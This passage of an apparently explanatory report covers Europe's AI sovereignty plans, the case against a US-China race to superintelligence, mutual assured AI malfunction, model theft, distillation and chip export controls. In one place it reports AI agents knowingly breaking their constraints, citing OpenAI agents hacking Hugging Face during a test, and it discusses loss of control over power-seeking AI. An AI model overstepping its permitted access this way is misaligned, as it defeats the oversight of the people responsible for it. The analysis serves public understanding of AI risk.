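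Euronews' *Allemagne* (2026) counted nearly 100 AI data centre projects in Germany in late November, including a new site in Leipzig. The Schwarz group plans to spend €11 billion on a data centre in Lübbenau, south-east of Berlin. Electricity could be a serious constraint, since Germany closed its last nuclear reactors in 2023 and, according to Geiping, its power generation has fallen to its 1985 level.

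### Shared European plans

The European Commission wants to pool the resources of member states. In February 2025 it proposed a €20 billion fund for up to five AI "gigafactories", data centres with about 100,000 advanced chips each, four times as many as JUPITER has. Companies and public bodies would own and run them together. By June 2025, the Commission had received 76 expressions of interest from 16 countries. The formal competition for funding, first planned for the end of that year, slipped into 2026.

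Five such data centres would have 500,000 chips, or about 3% of the world's total at the end of 2025 if each chip were equal to an H100. Newer chips are faster, which would raise the share, but the world total is also growing quickly. A gigafactory could still train a very capable model if one laboratory could use most of its chips. Dividing the computing time among hundreds of companies and universities would be politically easier and help more people, but it would not produce a frontier model.

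In October 2025 the Commission also announced a Frontier AI Initiative to bring European companies and researchers together. A related competition offers a team time on public supercomputers to build an open model with at least 400 billion parameters. Mistral's Large 3 was already bigger than that in December 2025. Size is a poor measure of ability, but the competition seems more likely to produce a useful public model than one that could rival the best American systems.

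Other proposals would create a "CERN for AI", named after the physics laboratory near Geneva that European countries jointly fund. The Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, put the cost at €30 billion to €35 billion over the first three years. The laboratory it proposes would have its own researchers and computers and would work on making AI trustworthy as well as capable. Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, has used the phrase for the gigafactories, but those are shared computers without a common research programme. CERN is an imperfect model because it publishes its results and has no commercial rivals. Member states might disagree about whether to publish a powerful AI model and whose companies could use it first.

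The table compares these sums with the $125 billion (about €108 billion) that one American company, Amazon, expected to spend on infrastructure in 2025, according to *Data-Center Buildout Goes Big*.

| Plan | Cost | Time Amazon would need to spend as much, at its 2025 rate |
|---|---|---|
| JUPITER supercomputer | €0.5 billion | 2 days |
| Industrial AI Cloud | €1 billion | 3 days |
| French national AI strategy | €2.4 billion | 8 days |
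| EU gigafactories | €20 billion | 10 weeks |
| "CERN for AI" | €30–35 billion over three years | 3 to 4 months |
| French investment pledges of February 2025 | €109 billion over several years | 1 year |

Amazon's spending includes warehouses, which makes the European plans look slightly smaller than they should. But spending has since risen. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend an average of about $180 billion each in 2026, and at that rate the times in the table would be almost a third shorter.

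### Whether to try to catch up

European researchers agreed in June that the suspension was a warning, but drew different conclusions from it. The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe* quotes several of them. Konrad Rieck of TU Berlin wants Europe to develop and run its own capable models, because Washington can switch off American ones "at any time, sometimes for opaque reasons". Gitta Kutyniok of LMU Munich calls for an "Airbus moment", with joint investment in models, chip design and efficient computing.

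Airbus is an encouraging example, since European governments created a rival to Boeing when many people thought they could not. But the first Airbus flew in 1972, and the company did not deliver more aircraft than Boeing until 2003. An airliner design can sell for decades, whereas an AI model may be out of date within a year, so a European laboratory would have to raise enormous sums repeatedly before it had much to sell.

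Paul Röttger of the Oxford Internet Institute thinks Europe cannot compete with models like Mythos and should secure access to them instead. He suggests contracts tied to investment in data centres, backed by credible trade threats. The threats would matter more than the contracts, because the American order overrode Anthropic's contracts with its European customers in June. Europe could threaten to withhold the machines that print the most advanced chips, which only ASML makes, using essential parts from the German companies Zeiss and Trumpf. But ASML also depends on American components, and if it stopped deliveries, Europe would soon run short of chips as well.

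The cost of matching the United States supports Röttger's argument. In February 2025 the Groupe d'études géopolitiques (2025), a Paris think tank, proposed that France should have at least a tenth of America's AI computing power, in line with the relative size of its economy. It estimated that this would cost €250 billion to €300 billion, more than twice the investment Macron had just announced. It put the cost of a European target at €600 billion to €850 billion. The same four American companies planned to spend about that much in 2026 alone. If Europe took several years to reach the target, the Americans would have moved further ahead by then.

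Röttger's argument does not rule out a much cheaper fallback, a weaker model that customers keep ready in case they lose access to the best American one. Sean Mullin wants Cohere to provide this kind of fallback. Open-weight models from China could also serve as one, but Matthias Hein of the University of Tübingen warns that companies may stop publishing such models, and he wants Europe to have several developers of its own. Europe now has Mistral and very few others, so another sale like DeepMind's would remove much of the fallback.

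A fallback is useful only if people can switch to it. Geiping points out that AI is becoming part of ordinary economic life, so losing access during a diplomatic dispute could seriously damage the European economy. Companies could reduce that risk by testing their systems with a second model before they need it. Governments could require hospitals, banks and power companies to run these tests. This would cost far less than a gigafactory, though it would not bring Europe closer to AGI.

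## The case that racing defeats its own purpose

France and Germany can stay out of a race to AGI because they have almost no chance of winning it. Katzke and Futerman argue that the United States should stay out as well, although it might win. They agree with supporters of a race that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and care above all about survival. They argue that if these beliefs are true, a race could lead to war, loss of control over the superintelligence, or the end of democracy in the country that wins.

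Rendall and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from what they call a triple risk: a country that races may lose the race, start a war, or lose control of the AI it builds. They write less about democracy at home than Katzke and Futerman do, and more about the possibility that the United States would come second.

### Why a rival might attack first

Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to remove a rival's ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons. If Chinese leaders believed an American project would do this, they would see its completion as the end of their security and would have to act before then. Katzke and Futerman think China might choose a limited attack on data centres or chip plants, using hackers, conventional missiles or even small nuclear weapons, and gamble that the United States would not respond with all-out nuclear war. In a war game Katzke and Futerman cite, the players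 who fell behind in the race regularly went to war.

Katzke and Futerman describe three ways the United States could race without much danger of war, and each weakens the case for racing. China might not realise how important superintelligence is, but then it would not be racing, and the United States would have no need to. The United States might keep its project secret, but other governments could track its electricity use, its chip supplies and the movements of its researchers. Or China might choose not to attack because it thought it could still win the race. But the race would then have to be close, and the United States would have no lead to use for work on safety. Aschenbrenner's plan depends on a long lead, which would give China its strongest reason to attack.

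If Chinese spies can steal the model, the American lead disappears, but security good enough to stop them would take away China's most peaceful way of keeping up.

Supporters of racing can reply that nuclear powers rarely attack one another, however frightened they are. In the early 1960s the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme, but it held back, and China tested its first bomb in October 1964. Both countries now have the means to retaliate. Rendall and colleagues accept much of this. They find it hard to imagine either country going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something that looks harmless, and they cite Wildeford's *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work* among the works expressing doubt that either would. Politicians who regard superintelligence as science fiction are also unlikely to start a war over it.

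In the RAND collection to which Kreps also contributed, the political scientist James Fearon argues that countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even from superintelligence. If he is right, that is another reason for calm, but it also removes much of the reason to race, because the winner could not dominate a nuclear power.

Rendall and colleagues still take the danger of war seriously. The United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and a government might do so again if it saw a rival's AI rapidly improving itself. War could also begin by miscalculation. Governments can count missiles but have no good way to measure AI, so each side might think it was stronger. A state that feared losing its nuclear weapons in a surprise attack might let a machine decide when to launch them, and the Soviet "dead hand" system is a partial precedent. Taiwan adds to the danger because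 it produces most of the world's advanced chips and China claims it. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* warns that the American habit of treating AI as a winner-takes-all contest raises the risk of war there.

### Mutual assured AI malfunction

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that fear of attack could keep the peace. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang joined Meta later that year. They expect rivals to sabotage any country's bid for dominance through AI, and call this mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction.

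The reasoning starts from a state that sees a rival approaching superintelligence. If the rival loses control of the system, everyone is in danger. If it keeps control, it can dominate everyone else. The state has reason to stop the project in either case, and it can choose from a ladder of increasingly violent methods:

1. Spies learn about the project, for example by breaking into employees' phones.
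2. Hackers or blackmailed insiders secretly damage the model or its training data. Training runs are unpredictable, so the developer may just think it has had a bad result.
3. Open cyberattacks disable the data centre's cooling or a nearby power station.
4. Missiles destroy the data centre.
5. The state threatens targets that have nothing to do with AI.

A leader who expects all this has little reason to begin. The resulting stalemate would postpone superintelligence without a long negotiation. Hendrycks and colleagues doubt that a country could escape the threat by hiding its computers underground. Construction could take three to five times as long as for an ordinary data centre and cost several hundred billion dollars, and saboteurs could strike before the site was finished.

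They therefore reject a Manhattan Project for superintelligence. They picture a compound in the American desert, visible to satellites and staffed by top researchers, many of them Chinese nationals, and they expect China to act before the project succeeded. They also reject a voluntary halt, because armed forces want the capabilities a halt would forbid and each side would suspect the other of secret work. They share Aschenbrenner's distrust of treaties but conclude that the United States should deter a race rather than try to win one.

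To maintain this kind of deterrence, Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to make clear how they would respond to a dangerous project and to build large data centres far from cities. They also want rivals to agree not to fortify their data centres. The United States and the Soviet Union made a similar bargain in 1972, when they limited missile defences so that each stayed vulnerable to the other. The threat of sabotage could also persuade a country to admit inspectors, who could confirm that a data centre was running only ordinary services.

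The comparison with nuclear weapons is weakest on who attacks first. Nuclear deterrence relies on the threat of retaliation for an attack, and a nuclear attack is unmistakable. MAIM would require a government to attack first, in response to research and probably on uncertain evidence. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), considers mutual sabotage a possible default, but says it would be stable only if each side could see enough of the other's work and do enough damage to it. David Abecassis, also of MIRI, argued in April 2025 that MAIM needed changes before it could work as deterrence.

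The two sides probably could not observe each other well enough. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that reliable observation is harder than Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge. Satellite photographs of a data centre can't show whether its chips are running a model for customers or training a new one, and they can't show better algorithms at all. DeepSeek's R1 surprised American investors in 2025, although the company had published the design of the underlying model weeks before.

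Sabotage may also do too little damage. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that cyberattacks have seldom had a severe effect, even in wars between countries with skilled hackers. If AI projects became hard to hack, missiles might be the only effective threat left. A government that wrongly believed its rival was training a dangerous model would then have to decide whether to bomb a nuclear power. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also expect algorithms and chips to keep improving until developers no longer need huge data centres, so MAIM could at best work for a limited time.

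In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, RAND researchers Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) examined the proposal soon after it appeared. Mazarr and Mueller have since helped develop alternatives. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes mutual restraint, reassurance and resilience in place of threats of preventive war. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes making America's AI industry and infrastructure harder to disrupt. Submarines and hardened silos had a calming effect during the Cold War because a country that could survive a first strike had less reason to launch one. Likewise, a country that could survive a rival's AI breakthrough would have less reason to attack. Another RAND paper, from July 2026, suggests that a country that loses the race to advanced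 AI could pull ahead later if it coped better with the disruption.

Doubts about sabotage give racing some support, because a well-guarded American project might succeed if China could not stop it. But China might try anyway, and a failed attack could start a war as easily as a successful one.

### Losing control of the winning system

Katzke and Futerman argue that the kind of progress that would let one country dominate is also the kind most likely to end in humans losing control of AI. Dominance requires a sudden leap in ability, which would leave little time to check whether methods for controlling weaker systems still worked on stronger ones. Military systems would also need to pursue goals without waiting for human approval, which would make their mistakes harder to catch.

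Rendall and colleagues say that some AI systems already knowingly break the rules meant to constrain them, and cite reports on OpenAI's agents hacking the company Hugging Face during a test in July 2026. In the 2023 survey of AI researchers, 40% thought there was at least an even chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043. Both findings make it risky to assume that people would keep control of a superintelligence, though neither shows that they would lose control.

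Supporters of racing reply that researchers need advanced systems to learn how to control them. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum answer that if racing doubles the speed of development, researchers have half as long to study each generation of systems before the next one replaces it. AI could speed up safety research too, but a government in a race would be tempted to use most of its AI to try to win.

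A race may also raise the level of risk a government will accept. Arthur Compton, a senior physicist on the Manhattan Project, said in 1959 that he would have stopped the project if the chance of the bomb igniting the atmosphere had been greater than about three in a million. Hendrycks and colleagues fear that officials in an AI race would accept a risk above 10%, more than 30,000 times Compton's limit, if they thought the alternative was defeat.

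### Who would control the winner's AI

The usual reason for wanting America to win is to protect democracy from China. Katzke and Futerman point out that whoever controlled an American superintelligence, perhaps one company, one project leader or part of the security services, would have the same advantage over other Americans as over foreign armies. A coup would become much easier, and democracy would depend on the goodwill of a few people.

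They argue that a race makes this worse because a secret, hurried project gives Congress, the courts and the public little chance to decide whom the system should obey. The system would need to refuse illegal orders, as soldiers should, and engineers alone should not decide which orders are illegal.

A supporter of racing could reply that American democracy might survive an American victory but would have very little chance of surviving a Chinese one. This is a fair answer if one of the two countries is bound to build superintelligence soon. If neither is, racing creates a danger to democracy that they would have avoided by waiting.

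### If only one side holds back

The best reply from supporters of racing is that if one side holds back, the other will win, and it may be less careful. Katzke and Futerman show the force of this argument with an example in which the United States could build superintelligence now with a 10% chance of losing control of it. If it waits, there is a 20% chance that China will build one and then either lose control of it or dominate the United States. A government that considers these outcomes equally bad will choose the lower risk and build, even though this means a 10% risk to humanity's survival.

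The example leaves out the danger of war. Suppose the American project also creates a 15% chance of a disastrous war before it is finished. The total risk from building is then nearly 24%, and waiting is safer. The 15% is invented, as are the example's other two figures, and the answer depends on all three.

The 20% chance of a Chinese superintelligence also depends partly on what the United States does. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that racing makes a rival more likely to race, both by frightening it and by persuading it that restraint is hopeless. Threats and agreements could have the opposite effect. If they reduced that chance to 5%, waiting would be the better choice even if there were no danger of war. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum don't say what a country should do if its rival is certain to race regardless, because they think no country is in that position.

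The history of the hydrogen bomb suggests that one country's restraint may not stop a race. In October 1949 a committee of scientists under Robert Oppenheimer advised the American government not to develop the weapon, partly in the hope of setting an example. President Truman overruled them three months later. Soviet physicists were already working on one, and Andrei Sakharov, who was among them, wrote in his memoirs that Soviet leaders would have seen American restraint as a trick or a sign of weakness and carried on.

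This is good evidence against relying on example alone. But a hydrogen bomb can't escape from its makers, so the United States could protect itself by building one too. If the first superintelligence project lost control of its system, a second project would not protect anyone from it, and would add a danger of its own. The racers' reply is therefore strong if the rival is determined to race and careless about safety, but much weaker if the rival is mostly reacting to the United States, which better describes what China's government has done in public so far.

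### Two races based on mistaken fears

On 2 August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter warning President Roosevelt that scientists might soon be able to make extremely powerful bombs from uranium, and that Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czechoslovak mines it had taken over. The fear of a German bomb was reasonable, because chemists in Berlin had discovered nuclear fission only eight months earlier.

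In early 1942, however, the German army decided that a bomb would not be ready in time to affect the war and gave up control of the research. On 4 June Werner Heisenberg, the programme's leading physicist, met the armaments minister, Albert Speer, who afterwards gave the scientists only modest support, mostly for work on a reactor. The US Army set up the Manhattan Project that August, so America's effort became a huge industrial one just after Germany had stopped seriously trying to build a bomb.

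The Americans did not find this out for more than two years. In November 1944 an intelligence mission called Alsos captured the papers of the physicist Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker in Strasbourg. Samuel Goudsmit, the mission's scientific head, concluded from them that Germany was not close to having a bomb. Joseph Rotblat, a physicist at Los Alamos, left the project around the end of the year because its original purpose no longer applied, but almost everyone else stayed. The United States tested its first bomb on 16 July 1945, ten weeks after Germany surrendered, and dropped two on Japan in August.

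Supporters of racing can fairly say that nobody in Washington could have known this in 1942, and that an atomic bomb in Hitler's hands would have been far worse than an unnecessary American project. That justifies starting the project, but not continuing it unchanged after the evidence arrived. By then the project had its own momentum and a new use for the bomb. An AI project might also gain momentum and find new uses that keep it going after the original reason for it has gone.

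Fear of a missile gap began with better evidence of a real competitor. In October 1957 the Soviet Union launched the first satellite, Sputnik, on a rocket that could also carry a warhead to America. The next month the Gaither Report, a secret study for President Eisenhower, warned that the Soviet Union might have a dangerous force of intercontinental missiles by 1959. In 1958 a National Intelligence Estimate, the American agencies' joint assessment, said the Soviet Union could have 500 by about 1962. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, encouraged such fears by boasting that his factories turned out missiles like sausages. John F. Kennedy made the gap an issue in the 1960 presidential election.

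A new estimate on 21 September 1961 put the number of Soviet launchers at between 10 and 25. The United States was ahead, but it kept building and eventually deployed 1,000 Minuteman missiles. Khrushchev sent missiles to Cuba in 1962, partly to make up for his shortage of long-range ones. After the crisis, the Soviet Union began a huge missile programme. By 1970 it had more intercontinental missiles than the United States, as Americans had wrongly feared it did ten years earlier.

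## Whether being first gives a lasting lead

The United States was the only country with atomic bombs from July 1945 until August 1949, yet it did not dominate the Soviet Union. During those years, Stalin tightened his control of eastern Europe and blockaded West Berlin. The Soviet Union also built its bomb sooner than most American officials expected, partly because the physicist Klaus Fuchs had given Moscow the American design. Anyone who expects the first country with AGI to dominate the rest needs a reason to think its lead would matter more than the American lead in atomic bombs did.

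### How a small lead could grow

The usual reason to expect a lasting lead is that AI could speed up AI research. Suppose two countries follow the same path, four months apart. While progress is steady, the leader has only a somewhat better model. Then its AI becomes good enough to do most of the research, and its progress becomes ten times as fast. In the four months before the rival reaches the same point, the leader makes as much progress as it would have made in 40 months at the old pace. The rival then speeds up too and stays four months behind, but that gap now equals more than three years of progress at the old pace. The leader could use its more advanced system to design weapons or break into the rival's military networks.

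According to Rendall and colleagues, more than half of the experts in the 2023 survey saw at least an even chance that technology would advance over ten times as fast within five years of AI outperforming people at most tasks. The experts were guessing, since nobody has observed such a speed-up, but Rendall and colleagues think that AI's current role in writing AI software may be an early stage of one.

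The gap in ability would shrink again if progress slowed. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite the argument that extra computing power and data bring diminishing returns, which makes it harder to advance the frontier than to catch up with it. AI systems might avoid this limit by inventing more efficient algorithms, unless those improvements also become harder to find.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also question how large a lead would have to be. Supporters of racing seem to imagine a level of AI that would defeat any AI even one level below it. But perhaps an AI at level 30 would defeat one at level 15, while no AI would defeat one just a level below it. A lead of a few months would then not be decisive unless an intelligence explosion widened the gap. Such an explosion would also make loss of control more likely, and no country would have the advantage if control were lost.

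For these reasons they lower the payoff for racing alone from 4 to 3, the same as for mutual restraint, and conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy. This result is weaker than it sounds, because in their revised table a state still loses nothing by racing if its rival holds back, and does better by racing if its rival races. Doubts about whether being first brings dominance make racing less attractive, but they don't by themselves give a state a reason to stop.

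### Whether the winner could disarm a nuclear power

James Fearon's chapter in the RAND collection by Kreps and colleagues argues in detail against the idea that AGI would give a country military dominance. He argues that nuclear weapons changed international politics because they let a country destroy its enemy's cities without first defeating its army. North Korea has 7% of America's population and a tiny economy. The United States has thousands more warheads but still can't safely invade it or make it give up its weapons. So even if AGI made a country enormously rich, it could not use that wealth to conquer a nuclear power.

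Fearon compares conflict before nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually wins, and a nuclear crisis to an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. A weaker country can therefore prevail over a stronger one if it cares more about the outcome.

AGI could change this only if it made possible either a first strike that destroyed all of an enemy's nuclear weapons or a nearly perfect defence against them. A first strike would have to hit submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stores at about the same time. If an attacker had an independent 99% chance of destroying each of 100 targets, the chance of destroying them all would be about 37%. Fearon adds that nobody could be sure of the 99%, because no one can rehearse such an attack, and the defender could add decoys. Hackers might disable the enemy's communications, but only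 for a time, so the attacker would still need to destroy the weapons.

He thinks a perfect defence would be even harder to achieve. Missiles can change course unpredictably, and a nuclear bomb can be delivered without one. Russia has been developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo, apparently in part because it worried about American missile defences. A desperate country could smuggle bombs into its enemy's cities in advance. If AI made submarines easy to find at sea, China could keep some in Lake Qinghai, far inland.

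Fearon's argument is persuasive against Aschenbrenner's expectation that better sensors and cheap interceptors would cancel nuclear deterrence. It has limits, some of which Fearon acknowledges. He has no answer to an AI that could manipulate or blackmail a country's leaders at will, though he thinks this fanciful. He also accepts that AGI could bring military advantages that fall short of cancelling nuclear deterrence. Better targeting might help China disable American forces at the start of an attack on Taiwan. A country that could remove every intruder from its own networks while shutting down its enemy's communications would have a large advantage in a conventional war, at least briefly.

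The argument also applies only to countries that have nuclear weapons. Canada and Germany have none and depend on the United States for protection. A country with the best AI could also pressure others without threatening to invade them, for example by cutting off their access to it, as the US government did in June 2026.

### From invention to use

A new technology changes the balance of power only when people make and use it on a large scale. Thomas Edison opened his first power stations in 1882, but electric motors did not supply half of the mechanical power in American factories until about 1920, partly because owners had to redesign the factories around them. Based on the history of such technologies, the scholars Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe doubt that a country could quickly turn advances in AI into military dominance (cited in Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum).

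Supporters of racing can reply that AGI would be unlike electricity because it could do much of the redesigning itself. That would help with engineering, but Fearon points out that turning an idea into a working weapon also takes thousands of decisions by people and organisations that want different things and hide information from one another, and intelligence alone does not settle such disputes. He suspects that the largest military gains would go to whichever country used AGI to make its arms factories far more efficient, and doing so may depend more on good government than on having AGI first.

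Slow adoption gives a rival time to catch up, but this delay matters less for purely digital uses. An AI that finds flaws in software needs no new factory, so a lead will probably have military value in cyberwarfare first.

### How a lead leaks away

The most direct way to catch up is to steal the model. A trained model is a file of numbers, and a thief who copies it gets the result of the whole training run. A common scale rates the security of AI companies from 1 to 5, where a company at 5 can resist the most determined efforts of the most capable states. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum report that the companies are generally thought to be at 2 or 3, and they don't expect a quick way to reach 4 or 5.

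There is no good public evidence that China has stolen a frontier model from an American company, though a successful thief would keep the theft secret. But in January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing trade secrets about the company's AI chips and data centres while he worked with Chinese companies.

A company can gain some of a stronger model's abilities without stealing the model itself by training on its answers, which is called distillation. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese companies, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. Anthropic has a commercial interest in the accusation, and it can't easily show how much the exchanges helped. Distillation works better for catching up than for overtaking, because the copy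 learns from a model that already exists. A company can prevent it by keeping its best model to itself, but then it earns nothing from selling access to that model.

Ideas also spread through publications and when people change jobs, and sometimes just knowing that something works is enough for others to reproduce it. OpenAI released a preview of its o1 reasoning model in September 2024 without explaining how it had trained the model. DeepSeek matched it with R1 a little over four months later.

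### How far behind Chinese models are

Epoch AI estimates that the best open-weight models lagged the best closed ones by an average of four months between 1 January and 28 May 2026. It compared models using an index that combines the results of many tests into one score. For each day, it took the best open-weight model released by then and found the last date on which the world's best model was not significantly better. The day's lag was the time since that date.

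"Not significantly better" is a generous standard, since the open-weight model has to score higher in only 5% of statistical resamplings of the test results. If its estimated score has to be higher, the average lag is six months. Epoch AI also found an average gap of 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart.

The comparison is between open and closed models, but comparing China with the United States in the spring of 2026 would have given a similar result. Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 in April, slightly more than a closed model that Alibaba released on the same day. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro scored 159.4 three days later.

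Later estimates, listed in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, are somewhat longer but cover narrower skills. The table puts them beside the earlier ones.

| Who measured | When | What the tests covered | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | January 2023 to October 2025 | General ability | 3 months |
| Epoch AI | January to May 2026 | General ability | 4 months (6 on the stricter standard) |
| AISI | Model released in June 2026 | Cyber tasks | 4 to 7 months |
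| Epoch AI | September 2026 | Furniture assembly from photographs | About 7 months |
| Epoch AI | October 2026 | Cyber tasks | 6 to 7 months |

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. It performed about as well as an Anthropic model from four months earlier on short cyber tasks, and about as well as one from seven months earlier on longer simulated attacks. AISI had previously found gaps of six to ten months. Epoch AI's October figure for a newer Z.ai model, GLM-5.3, doesn't show that the gap has widened again, because Epoch AI and AISI used different tests. CAISI, AISI's American counterpart, judged GLM-5.2 "significantly less capable" at cyber tasks than the strongest closed American models. These cyber results don't show how far behind China is in science or AI research.

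The general figures probably understate the gap. Developers can tune their models to well-known public tests, and Epoch AI says open-weight models tend to do worse on private ones. *How far behind are open models?* finds that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two, although faults in the services that host open models may exaggerate the gap on private tests. American companies also keep some of their strongest models unreleased, so Epoch AI cannot measure them. Lambert (2026), in *Reading today's open-closed performance gap*, expects open models to always be catching up to closed ones, but warns that a single number hides which abilities they have matched.

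A model that is six months behind can still be dangerous. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks, for roughly $1,000 each, before users received the fixes.

Despite these problems, the general lag on Epoch AI's index has stayed at a few months since 2023, even though American companies have spent far more and had far better chips. This is the best evidence that leads in AI don't last long. It is weaker evidence about what will happen if AI takes over most AI research, because no company is known to have reached that point during the period the index covers.

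### Using chips to hold a lead

Spies can copy a model, but they can't take the data centres needed to run it at scale. If AI does the research, a country with more chips can run more AI researchers. The United States could run about seven copies of a model for every Chinese one, based on current shares of the world's AI compute and assuming both countries used the same fraction of their chips for research. Export controls, which legally limit sales of chips and chipmaking tools abroad, are meant to preserve this difference even when the algorithms leak. In September 2022 President Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, said that in some technologies the United States had to keep "as large of a lead as possible".

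The first broad controls, introduced on 7 October 2022, banned sales to China of equipment for making advanced chips and of chips that both calculated quickly and exchanged data quickly with other chips. Nvidia responded with the H800, which calculated as fast as its best chip but exchanged data more slowly. DeepSeek used about 2,000 H800s to train the model on which R1 was built. In October 2023 the Biden administration banned the H800 as well. Nvidia then designed the H20, which calculated much more slowly but was good at running trained models.

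The Trump administration changed its policy on chip sales to China several times. In April 2025 it required a licence for the H20, which in effect stopped sales. It reversed the decision in July, and in August it agreed to allow sales in return for 15% of the revenue. In December Trump said he would allow sales of the H200, which calculates more than six times as fast as the H20, in return for 25% of the revenue. Supporters of these sales argued that Chinese developers who could buy American chips would remain dependent on them. Opponents replied that the United States was selling its main advantage.

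Throughout this time, Chinese companies could rent chips that they were not allowed to buy. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became leading importers of AI chips as data centres there served Chinese customers, according to the National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) released a rule that it said was meant to prevent companies from getting round the existing controls "through remote computing arrangements" in third countries (BIS, 2026).

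A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips to a foreign data centre if it knows that the data centre will give Chinese companies access to more than a set amount of computing power. The limit equals about 757 H100 chips, by The National Law Review's calculation. If a data centre won't say who its customers are, the supplier must treat this as a warning sign and resolve the doubt before selling. Suppliers also need a licence to send chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, though recipients with American headquarters are excluded, according to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). The rule also makes it harder for Chinese companies to have their own chip designs manufactured abroad.

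The limit, equivalent to 757 H100s, is low enough to hinder Chinese AI companies. With that many chips, DeepSeek's final training run for the model R1 is built on would take about five months. The chips that ByteDance reportedly uses in Malaysia are almost 50 times the limit, even if each is only as fast as an H100. Renting from several data centres at once may not get around the limit, since it applies to the combined total across linked data centres. But the rule covers exports, so as written it does not apply to chips that a Chinese company rents inside the United States.

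The effects of the US licence requirement for remote access to computing power were still unknown in early December. Data centres that already exceed the limit have 90 days from 19 November to get a licence, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026). The government could also grant many licences, because it will consider applications case by case.

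### Whether the controls slow China down

Liang Wenfeng's complaint that DeepSeek lacked chips rather than money is good evidence that the export controls hurt, because he had little reason to exaggerate an American success. In August 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that DeepSeek had tried to train a new model on chips from the Chinese company Huawei, failed, and gone back to Nvidia's, which delayed the model. In June 2025 an American official, Jeffrey Kessler, told Congress that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. Even if each had matched an Nvidia H100, together they would have provided little more than 1% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025.

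There is also evidence that the controls help China's chipmakers by giving them customers. A Chinese company that can buy Nvidia's best chips has little reason to use worse ones, but one that can't will buy Huawei's and help improve them. In May 2025 Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, called the controls a failure and said Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95% to 50% in four years. He was not neutral, since he wanted to sell more chips to China, but a loss of that size would mean much more revenue for Nvidia's Chinese competitors.

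The Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, gave evidence for both sides on 20 November 2026. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, he said the H200 was still the best chip China could buy with a licence, but Chinese companies were ordering few because they were trying to build their own. He thought they were "probably many years behind". If he is right, China is giving up computing power now to be independent later. But he was defending his own government's policy and gave no figures.

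It is hard to say how much of China's effort the export controls caused. Beijing set up its first national chip fund in 2014, eight years before the first broad controls, and would probably have kept investing without them. The controls on chips encourage China to build its own industry, but the controls on chipmaking equipment hold that industry back. Together they seem likely to slow Chinese AI for some years, while making it more likely that China eventually has a strong chip industry. That result would be good for the United States if AGI comes soon and being first matters, but bad if the contest lasts for decades.

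### What a four-month lead would buy

Suppose the leader is four months ahead and stops for three months of safety work. If the rival keeps going at the same pace, the leader has one month left. But the lead is the time the rival needs to catch up, so it shrinks further if the rival speeds up.

| What happens during the safety work | Time the rival needs to catch up | Time the safety work takes | Lead left |
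|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing changes | 4 months | 3 months | 1 month |
| The rival works a third faster | 3 months | 3 months | None |
| The rival works twice as fast | 2 months | 3 months | 1 month behind |
| The rival and the safety work both go twice as fast | 2 months | 1.5 months | Half a month |
| Only the safety work goes twice as fast | 4 months | 1.5 months | 2.5 months |

The lead is therefore fragile, because the rival would need to become only a third faster to erase what remains of it, and better algorithms or a stolen model could easily make it that much faster. The leader does best in the last row, where it uses its own advanced AI for safety research and the rival has nothing similar. But safety research may not speed up that much, since some of it consists of people checking the AI's work.

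A single American company has a much smaller lead than the country does. In April 2026, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all had models within about three points of the top of Epoch AI's index, while the Chinese model Kimi K2.6 was almost eight points behind. If one of these companies had stopped for three months, another American company would probably have overtaken it long before a Chinese one caught up.

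## What formal models say about racing and safety

Whether a country would give up part of its lead for safety depends on how much it fears coming second, how much the safety work would slow it down, and what it expects its rival to do. In all the mathematical models researchers have built of these choices, competition can push sensible people into risks they would rather avoid. But the models produce opposite results on whether the prospect of a worse catastrophe would make anyone stop, because they differ in a few assumptions about what happens to a country that holds back.

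### Trading safety for speed

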